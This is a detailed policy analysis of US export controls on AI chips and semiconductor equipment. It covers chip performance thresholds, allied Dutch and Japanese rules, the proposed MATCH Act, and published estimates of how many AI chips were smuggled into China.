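The rules formally define TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of "multiply-accumulate" steps a chip can perform, in trillions per second. In each step, which is the operation that makes up most AI work, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet speeds already include that doubling, so TPP is the datasheet speed multiplied by the bit length.

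Manufacturers often advertise a chip's speed with sparsity, which assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data and doubles the figure. The rule uses the speed without sparsity.

Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 gives 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 8-bit figure of 624 trillion gives the same TPP. Nvidia lists the chip's area as 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04.

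Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 8 bits with sparsity. Halving that and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, a technology news article, gives the area as 814 square millimetres, so the density is 19.4.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a news explainer, gives the same figure. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia made the H20 by cutting down the H100's silicon, and dividing the H20's TPP by the same 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9.

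| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 300 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

The H20 narrowly passes the 2023 test. Its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 at which it would have needed advance notice to BIS. Its density also has to stay under 3.2, which at this TPP requires an area of more than 740 square millimetres, and the H20 has 814. Wccftech reports that only 78 of the 144 processing blocks on the silicon are active. The idle blocks still count towards the area, so a large chip with some blocks switched off has a lower density than a smaller chip with the same processing power.

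### What the H20 could still do

The H20 has 15% of the H100's power as measured by TPP. Yet Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that it would be over 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model rather than training one). Nvidia already had samples when they published this on 9 November 2023, just over three weeks after BIS released the new rule and eight days before its general effective date.

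A language model produces its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again. The processor spends much of this time waiting for data, so faster memory helps more than a faster processor. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100's. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory speed.

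Inference matters more now than it did in 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out in *The H20 Problem* that inference has become central to training and improving models as well as to serving customers. In January 2026 BIS finally used memory bandwidth alongside total processing performance (TPP) to sort processors, but in a rule that eased sales of the H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

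The Institute for Progress argued that BIS could have blocked the H20 under its existing controls on end uses such as supercomputers, without changing the chip thresholds. The H20's speed gives this argument some support. Wccftech lists the chip at 44 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, so about 4,500 of them would reach the 200-petaflop limit for supercomputers, and AI companies build larger clusters than that. For the controls to apply, though, exporters would still have to know that a buyer planned such a cluster.

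### Limits on chip factories

The 2022 rule also set limits for Chinese fabs. A fab counts as advanced if it makes any of the following:

- logic chips, meaning processors, at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or with three-dimensional transistors
- DRAM, the working memory in computers, at 18 nanometres or less
- NAND, the flash memory used for storage, with 128 or more layers.

The nanometre figure for logic chips is a generation label and no longer measures any part of the chip. A smaller number means more transistors in the same space.

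BIS controls some machines for all of China because they are useful only for advanced chips. Many others work equally well for old and new chips, and American firms could keep selling those to older Chinese fabs. They needed a licence only if they knew the machine was going to an advanced fab. For a fab above the limits, the licence requirement covered almost anything a supplier might send, including ordinary parts. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* calls these the strictest controls in the package, though not necessarily the most effective, because they depended on what the seller knew. A Chinese fab could order a machine for 28-nanometre production and then use it for 7-nanometre production.

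The boundary between one fab and another was also unclear. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had an advanced fab and an older one joined by a bridge, and an automatic overhead track carried wafers between them. Suppliers could legally equip the older fab. In December 2024, BIS told exporters to treat a physical link to an advanced fab as a warning sign.

### The rule on US persons

American companies and citizens also help run machines that contain nothing American, and ordinary export controls don't cover those machines. BIS instead used its power under the 2018 act to regulate what US persons do in support of nuclear weapons, missiles and other weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons and that China's mixing of civilian and military industry made it hard to tell when they would. It therefore requires US persons to get a licence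 before helping an advanced Chinese fab, even if they don't know what the chips are for.

BIS took a year to settle the drafting. In January 2023 it published the guidance that Estevez had promised on the rule's scope, but it did not add an exemption for clerical and administrative work to the regulation itself until October 2023. Commenters also raised problems that better drafting could not solve. One pointed out that foreign companies could often replace an American employee with someone of another nationality and keep shipping. Another worried that engineers would give up their citizenship. BIS replied that it "highly discourages" this and that anyone considering it should not assume they could come back.

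### SMIC's 7-nanometre chips

In September 2023, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, two generations beyond the 14-nanometre limit. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that the controls had failed.

SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used older deep ultraviolet ones, whose longer wavelength cannot print lines as close together in one pass. To get around this, the fab prints some of the lines, then prints others in the gaps, and repeats this until the pattern is complete. CSIS compares it to building up a detailed picture from several simpler stencils. TSMC made its early 7-nanometre chips this way, so the method was already known.

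The method is expensive because each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometres, and mistakes ruin chips. CSIS reports that SMIC once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but its output was still in the low tens of thousands at the end of 2024.

The phone is weaker evidence against the 2022 rule than it seemed, because SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, three months before the rule was released. But those earlier sales make the 14-nanometre limit harder to explain as a forecast. The limit applied to what suppliers could knowingly support, and SMIC had already passed it with machines it owned. The controls seem to have restricted the volume of SMIC's advanced production rather than shutting it down, as Estevez had claimed they would.

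### The December 2024 additions

On 2 December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that HBM makes up about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. Until the change, Huawei could design an AI processor, have SMIC make it, and legally buy the memory from abroad, mostly from Samsung.

The new control has its own measure, memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the memory package in square millimetres. CSIS reports that the effective ban starts above 3.3. HBM2, a type of memory from 2016, can still go to China if the seller deals directly with the final user and the memory isn't for AI. Everything newer needs a licence that BIS will normally refuse.

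The export controls on memory don't cover memory already attached to a processor. The H20 carries HBM3, which Huawei could no longer buy on its own, but the chip stayed legal to export because BIS didn't change the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. Some American toolmakers had moved production to countries such as Malaysia and could legally ship from there to advanced Chinese fabs, as long as no US person took part. Under the new rule, a machine can fall under US control if it contains a single chip made with American equipment. Nearly every chip is made that way, so the rule can reach nearly every chipmaking machine in the world. It applies to the most advanced tools for China as a whole, and to a much longer list, including tools that help with repeated exposure, for 16 companies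 with close links to Huawei. Countries with equivalent controls are exempt.

The third change added about 140 names to the Entity List, mostly Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. The additions did not include CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM and one of only two Chinese firms that CSIS thinks have a credible route to advanced HBM. CXMT was also an enormous customer for equipment makers, having raised its output from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. CSIS thinks equipment makers found the business too attractive to lose, and cites an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government lobbied hard to keep CXMT off the list. If that is right, the omission is an example of Culpepper's quiet business power, aided by a foreign government.

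The additions also came late. Reuters reported in July 2024 that HBM was a likely target, and Chinese firms were stockpiling it by early August, four months before the rule. BIS already knew of this risk in 2023, when it rejected requests for longer notice periods, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS published its most ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Earlier rules had applied to China and to countries that might pass chips on to it. This one extended licensing worldwide and sorted countries into three groups.

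Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could import advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off. For most other countries, BIS now used TPP to cap total imports. Each could generally import up to 790 million points through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count towards the cap. Companies that met security conditions could qualify for more.

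The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers set during training that anyone would need to run a copy of the model. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. BIS had not previously controlled the export of AI models in this way.

There was a reasonable argument for the caps. Chips were reaching China through third countries, and limiting the total would limit how many could leak. It would also keep the largest data centres in the United States and among its closest partners. But the rule in effect publicly ranked friendly governments, and it put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top group. The European Commission objected the day it was announced, and Nvidia attacked it openly.

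Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department under Donald Trump announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Since the caps never came into force, nobody knows whether they would have reduced smuggling or sent buyers to other suppliers.

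### Could officials have set better limits?

Officials had good reasons for the 2022 thresholds. They wrote them before ChatGPT, when far fewer people were training very large models and it was less clear which features of a chip would matter most. They also wanted to act before the H100 reached China in quantity. The A100 was the obvious chip to base the limit on, and a much lower limit would have caught gaming cards and other ordinary products, as the exemptions in the 2023 rule show. BIS also said it had expected some unintended effects and had issued an interim final rule partly so it could correct them.

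BIS did correct many mistakes. It received 43 relevant comments on 78 topics, and some exposed clear errors in the 2022 rule. The rule measured operations per second without defining "operation", which has no agreed meaning in the industry. It also mistakenly required licences for certain computer technology going to any country except Canada. BIS agreed that it hadn't intended this and fixed it a year later. Comments before the rule took effect would probably have caught both errors.

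Advance comments would have been less likely to close the A800 gap. Nvidia was best placed to notice it and had good reason to keep quiet. BIS says it consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before the 2022 rule and worked closely with them on the new definition afterwards. Culpepper warns about this kind of dependence on company knowledge. Even so, the 2023 rule was strict. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* found that it blocked Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X and MI300 as well as Nvidia's A800 and H800.

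Uncertainty is a much weaker defence for the H20. By November 2023, Patel and colleagues had published what the chip could do. The following month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the H20 stayed legal until April 2025. Nvidia at one point told investors it expected to sell more than a million of them to China in 2024, for $12 billion.

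Part of the explanation may be that officials were content with the compromise. CSIS lists continued sales of weaker chips as one of the original aims of the controls, because the revenue supports American firms. Chipmakers will design products to fall just below any threshold that allows some sales, and the H20 was far worse than the H100 for training, which was the main concern at the time. On this view, BIS misjudged the importance of inference, but chipmakers did not outwit it.

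Raimondo's department could have responded to the H20 faster under existing procedures. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. The October 2023 rule was supposed to give companies 30 days, but within about a week the government told Nvidia that the limits on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately, TMTPost reported.

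## Did allied governments adopt matching controls?

The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, about ten months after the United States. BIS could stop Nvidia's sales with a letter because Nvidia is an American company, but ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and neither country had agreed to match the new American controls in October 2022. The Dutch and Japanese rules were narrower than the American ones and let the companies go on repairing machines in China's most advanced fabs. In 2026 members of Congress proposed a law to close that gap.

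### Why equipment needed allies

The United States could control AI chips almost alone because the foreign direct product rule covered chips made in TSMC's fabs and China had no other source of equally good chips.

In chipmaking equipment, Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies in machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip, and no American company makes advanced lithography machines. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, an early analysis of the October 2022 rules, reported companies' warnings that Chinese buyers would "revise their shopping lists" without similar allied controls.

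BIS had some leverage over the foreign machines because they contain American parts. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, for example. But BIS didn't use this leverage at first. Washington usually adopted stricter controls first and then gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes. The ban on US persons, however, affected ASML at once. CSIS reports that the company told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rules. Its Dutch engineers could continue serving them.

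### From no agreement to the 2023 rules

American officials had talked to allies earlier in 2022 without result. After releasing the rules, they admitted that no ally had promised anything and that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Estevez said he was confident of a deal before anyone could develop foreign equivalents to American technology, but in lithography the best equipment in the world was already foreign.

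The United States still had reasons to act before its allies. Long negotiations would have given China time to divide them, and the United States had more leverage in 2022 than it expected to have later. The drawback was that the Dutch and Japanese governments had to negotiate over a policy Washington had already announced.

On 27 January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding with Sullivan in Washington. The three governments published no text. ASML said within days that, as far as it knew, officials still had to work out the details and put them into law.

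The Dutch trade minister told parliament in a March letter that controls were coming, without naming China or ASML. Japan published its draft rule at the end of that month and took public comments on it, which BIS had not done before issuing its own rule. The table measures each delay from the day BIS released the corresponding American rule.

| Equipment | US rule | Allied rule in force | Delay |
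|---|---|---|---|
| 23 types of tool, including deposition, etching and cleaning | 7 October 2022 | Japan, 23 July 2023 | 9½ months |
| ASML immersion lithography, NXT:2000i and newer | 7 October 2022 | Netherlands, 1 September 2023 | Almost 11 months |
| ASML immersion lithography, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 17 October 2023 | Netherlands, 7 September 2024 | Almost 11 months |

Immersion machines are the best deep ultraviolet machines. They print finer lines by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The 2023 Dutch rule separated the models by overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one exposure on top of another. A fab that prints a pattern in several passes, as SMIC does for its 7-nanometre chips, needs good overlay. The rule covered immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, which left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Those models can still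 make 7-nanometre chips, but with more errors.

In October 2023, before the Dutch acted, BIS claimed jurisdiction over the two older models if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese fab. When the Netherlands added them to its own list in September 2024, ASML began applying to the Dutch government for licences instead of BIS. So the delay in the last row of the table mattered less in practice than the one above it, and the Dutch extension was partly a way for the Netherlands to take back licensing decisions from BIS. In April 2025 the Dutch government also extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment.

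### What China bought in the meantime

BIS had said that a six-month delay would let Chinese buyers stockpile machines, and the allies took longer than that. The delay was longer still for ASML's newer immersion machines, because Dutch licences allowed some deliveries until the end of 2023, almost 15 months after the American rule.

Chinese fabs used the time to buy more machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, says China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines.

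Stockpiling doesn't account for all of this. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders while customers elsewhere put off deliveries, and that many of the machines were for ordinary chips. Digital Pakistan, a news site, puts ASML's revenue from China at about €27 billion over three years, or between 26% and 36% of the company's total each year. That figure includes sales that no government wanted to stop, so the gap was worth at most that much.

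A licence requirement can also allow some sales. After September 2024 ASML needed a Dutch licence for every immersion machine it sent to China, but it could still get licences for older models going to fabs that made older chips. SMIC's connected fabs showed that a supplier may not know what a fab will do with a machine once it arrives.

### Repairs and spare parts

The bigger difference is over servicing machines China already owns. Lithography machines need constant servicing by the manufacturer, so toolmakers keep staff inside customers' fabs. Cutting off that service would reduce the value of the machines China bought before the rules changed.

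American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't do this work in advanced Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do it, even on machines they could no longer sell there and even in fabs known to make advanced chips.

Part of the reason is that the American limits on advanced fabs cover even ordinary spare parts, while the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 mainly covered listed equipment. Under those controls, the buyer's plans for an unlisted part mattered much less.

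The second Trump administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments in its first months over maintenance by ASML and Tokyo Electron staff. ChinaTalk wrote its description after those talks, so they can't have achieved much.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Washington needed less help from the governments of Taiwan and South Korea because it could already pressure their companies directly. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix needed BIS's permission to keep equipping their fabs in China, and saw their one-year licences as a "warning" rather than an "olive branch", CSIS reports.

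When BIS widened the foreign direct product rule for equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not Taiwan or South Korea, which had not adopted similar controls at that point. Taiwan moved closer in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers, but neither government has gone as far as Japan or the Netherlands.

### Did secrecy help?

Keeping the January 2023 deal private probably made it easier to reach. The Dutch cabinet could present its rule as general security policy, and Japan's trade minister could say that the controls weren't aimed at any particular country. This was formally true, since both sets of rules also apply to many destinations besides China. Both governments had controls in force within about seven months of the deal, which is quick by Washington's standards.

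It's less clear that leaving out China's name did much to placate China. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule, China announced export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. The timing doesn't prove that this was retaliation, but Beijing understood that the Dutch rule was aimed at China.

The secrecy also made the deal hard to enforce. With no published text, outsiders can't tell whether the Netherlands and Japan refused to stop servicing, promised to stop later or were never asked. If a member of Congress and a Dutch minister disagree about whether the two countries broke a promise, neither has a text to cite.

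Still, secrecy explains the vagueness of the commitments better than their limited scope, since a public treaty might have been just as narrow. The two governments had more trade at stake than the United States did and saw China as less of a threat. In an open debate, the Dutch parliament would have had the same reasons to protect ASML's repair business, and perhaps more pressure to do so.

### The CoCom comparison

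Western governments had run a quiet export control system before. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom remained a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty because some members wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc, much as the Dutch and Japanese preferred not to name China. But its members met regularly in Paris and negotiated common lists of banned goods. The January 2023 deal produced no such body. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is too loose to replace it because its 42 participants include Russia and each decides for itself what to license.

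*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, uses CoCom's history to argue that the controls on China will weaken over time. It gives three reasons.

Export controls that start small tend to grow. American officials kept widening CoCom's scope, partly because civilian and military technology overlap and partly because looking tough on Moscow was good politics. By the late 1970s the Pentagon wanted to control manufacturing know-how as well as finished goods. Longer control lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to defect. The chip controls have also grown since 2022, but the Dutch have so far extended their own rules rather than abandoning them.

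Countries also get around export controls. The Soviet Union got much of what CoCom banned through smuggling, spying and third countries. It fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at using what it got, and China doesn't have that problem.

Enforcing export controls sets allies against each other. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and an investigation traced these to milling machines from Toshiba in Japan and Kongsberg in Norway. Frustrated by weak enforcement, Washington imposed controls directly on allied companies, which caused crises in its alliances. These crises occurred even though the allies shared a fear of the Soviet Union and traded little with it, whereas today's allies trade heavily with China and fear it less.

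Supporters of the chip controls can reasonably reply that they don't need to stop China forever, and there is evidence that CoCom bought time. The article itself cites Philip Hanson, a historian of Soviet technology imports, who concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. A Pentagon official who ran export controls estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, although the CIA later found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected.

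CoCom also had to watch many suppliers of a huge range of goods, including trucks and power-generating equipment, while only a few companies make the most advanced chip machines. Once the milling machines reached the Soviet Union, their suppliers had much less control over them than ASML has over its machines, which depend on its engineers. These differences are a strong argument for controls on equipment, but only if allies restrict servicing, which they haven't done.

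### What the MATCH Act would do

Congress's answer was the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties. Its basic idea is to give allies 150 days to match American controls on equipment, after which the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, sets out this schedule:

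- Within 60 days of the law's enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and fabs it covers. Talks with allies begin immediately.
- Within 90 days, they brief Congress on the talks and on what incentives they could offer.
- Within 150 days, they certify for each supplier country either that it has adopted the controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm national security.
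- If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to that country's equipment, parts and servicing.

The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". They could lift the American controls when the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its controls.

The bill goes well beyond the 2023 controls. It covers all immersion lithography machines and would normally ban their sale anywhere in China, whatever chips the buyer makes. It also covers every fab belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, so a supplier could no longer equip an old SMIC fab next to a new one. "Servicing" includes remote help, software updates and training. The countrywide ban exempts existing fabs owned by companies based outside China, such as Samsung's.

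The bill extends controls to foreign machines by covering any item with "more than zero percent" American content, or with a chip presumed to be made with American technology or equipment. BIS had already used both approaches, in 2023 and 2024. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to use them against an ally that missed the deadline, whereas until now it could choose to wait.

The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement the "best and most sustainable path to alignment" but sets a deadline that most legislatures would struggle to meet. It also seems to contain a drafting error. The talks are about "covered" equipment, but an ally must control "all" chipmaking equipment to be certified. Read literally, that would include machines the United States doesn't restrict itself.

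The sponsors say the bill is partly about fairness to American companies, which can't compete for business that ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to do.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the annual defence bill, whose text came out on 8 December 2026, included a softened version. An earlier House amendment had removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep holes at low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. McGuire, who helped design the 2022 rules, said the December text would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy.

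### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach outside the United States. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In December 2024, well before the bill existed, a minister had already told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the Netherlands makes its own decisions on export controls.

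Dutch ministers first tried persuasion. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June 2026 to meet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, partly hoping to show that further restrictions were unnecessary. In November, Sjoerdsma said the talks were going well, but the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive then gave the bill new momentum. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reports that by December he was saying the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect". The defence bill's text came out the day before his next round of meetings in Washington.

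Allied governments have money at stake as well as principle. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026, according to a parliamentary question to the Dutch government. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. The investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because of the bill. A loss of that size would hurt the company but wouldn't threaten its survival. Japan's Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon could lose business too.

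ASML argues that a ban would push China to build its own machines faster. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said so in October 2026, and its then chief executive said much the same in 2021, when he predicted that China would manage without foreign suppliers in 15 years. ASML has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and China was trying to replace foreign machines anyway. But the argument has some merit, because a ban on the older machines would give Chinese toolmakers a large home market without ASML.

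CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that cutting off CXMT and YMTC could raise memory prices during an existing shortage, and that China could retaliate with controls on critical minerals. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

The United States tried similar pressure in 1982, when the Reagan administration banned European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, backed their companies, and Reagan lifted the ban after five months. ASML would probably find it harder to defy Washington because it depends so much on American parts. Over time it could try to replace those parts, and each replacement would reduce future US bargaining power.

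## How were the controls evaded, and how well were they enforced?

Controls on chipmaking machines depended on the Dutch and Japanese governments, while controls on AI chips depended more on what happened after the chips were sold to companies in countries like Singapore or Malaysia. BIS had few people there and needed local help to inspect anything. Chinese companies got restricted computing power in four main ways, some of them legal.

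| Route | Position under US rules |
|---|---|
| Buying before a rule took effect | Legal |
| Diversion through a third country | Illegal without a licence |
| Ordering from a foreign chipmaker through an intermediary | Illegal without a licence if the chips were for a listed company such as Huawei |
| Renting chips in a data centre outside China | Generally legal until November 2026; large rentals now need a licence |

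Stockpiling was the simplest way around the controls. Huawei stockpiled chips in 2020, Chinese fabs bought extra machines in 2023, and Chinese firms hoarded HBM in 2024. Sales of the H20, which was legal from its launch until April 2025, give some idea of how many AI chips buyers could stockpile. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s in that period, for chips with the combined power of about 220,000 H100s. Many buyers presumably wanted the chips for immediate use, so this is an upper limit on H20 stockpiling.

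### How many chips did smugglers move?

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks legal. A company outside China buys chips that it can import without a licence, then re-exports them to China without the required licence. US export law applies to the chips wherever they are, so a foreign reseller can break it without entering the United States. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling these chips inside China, and dealers there advertise them openly.

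Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after BIS closed the A800 gap. Allen, the CSIS analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of such smuggling before October 2023. By mid-2024, reporters at The Information, a technology news site, had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its authors, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, simulated shell companies buying small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies acting as fronts by buying in bulk from chip or server makers and passing on some of their purchases. They took plausible values for the number of fronts and the size of orders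 from press reports, then ran the simulation many times with different combinations. They also found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call this data "patchy and likely unreliable". They estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

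Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate covers a longer period. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as more than one.) The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute, and the top of the range would be more than half.

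Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side, and gave more weight to the first. For the export side, it added up the chips publicly alleged to have been diverted or gone missing in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got 700,000.

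Epoch AI also compared its results with those of CNAS and of an analyst at ChinaTalk, all in H100-equivalents.

| Period | Estimate by | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| To end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
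| To end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because successful smuggling leaves no public record. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, with a median of 25%, based partly on a loose analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The figures for dealers are just as uncertain. Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million, although neither extreme is likely.

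The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for counting dealers. Epoch AI's combined range is also narrower than the range for either of its two approaches, because averaging them cancels out some of the error. The narrower range would be justified if the errors were independent, but some of the same chips and news stories probably appear in both approaches.

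### What have prosecutors proved?

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of allegations, and neither had been through a trial when Epoch AI compiled the list.

The larger case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men connected with the company, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the men sold servers worth $2.5 billion to an intermediary that was sending them on. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth eventually did. An indictment is stronger evidence than a press report, because a grand jury has found enough evidence for a trial, but it is weaker than a conviction.

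The evidence in the other case, Megaspeed, consists of investigative reporting and official suspicion. The only case for which Epoch AI cites a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s, less than 1% of the computing power on the list. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents. That may be right, given how much smuggling must go unnoticed, but it is a probability judgement, and no court has established anything close to that number.

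### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. The account of its early history comes mostly from Chris McGuire, who helped design the 2022 rules and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), a summary of his analysis, Megaspeed became an Nvidia-certified cloud provider in November 2023. Four days earlier, its ownership had passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, later a Megaspeed executive, to a new Singapore entity. Three weeks before the ownership change, BIS had extended its chip controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

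At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a major customer, raised billions of dollars and spent a similar amount on AI chips. Suppliers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singapore company.

The main allegation concerns about 50,000 Nvidia processors that are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest might have gone to China, or some might have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't count. Epoch AI's model allows for Megaspeed having diverted none of them.

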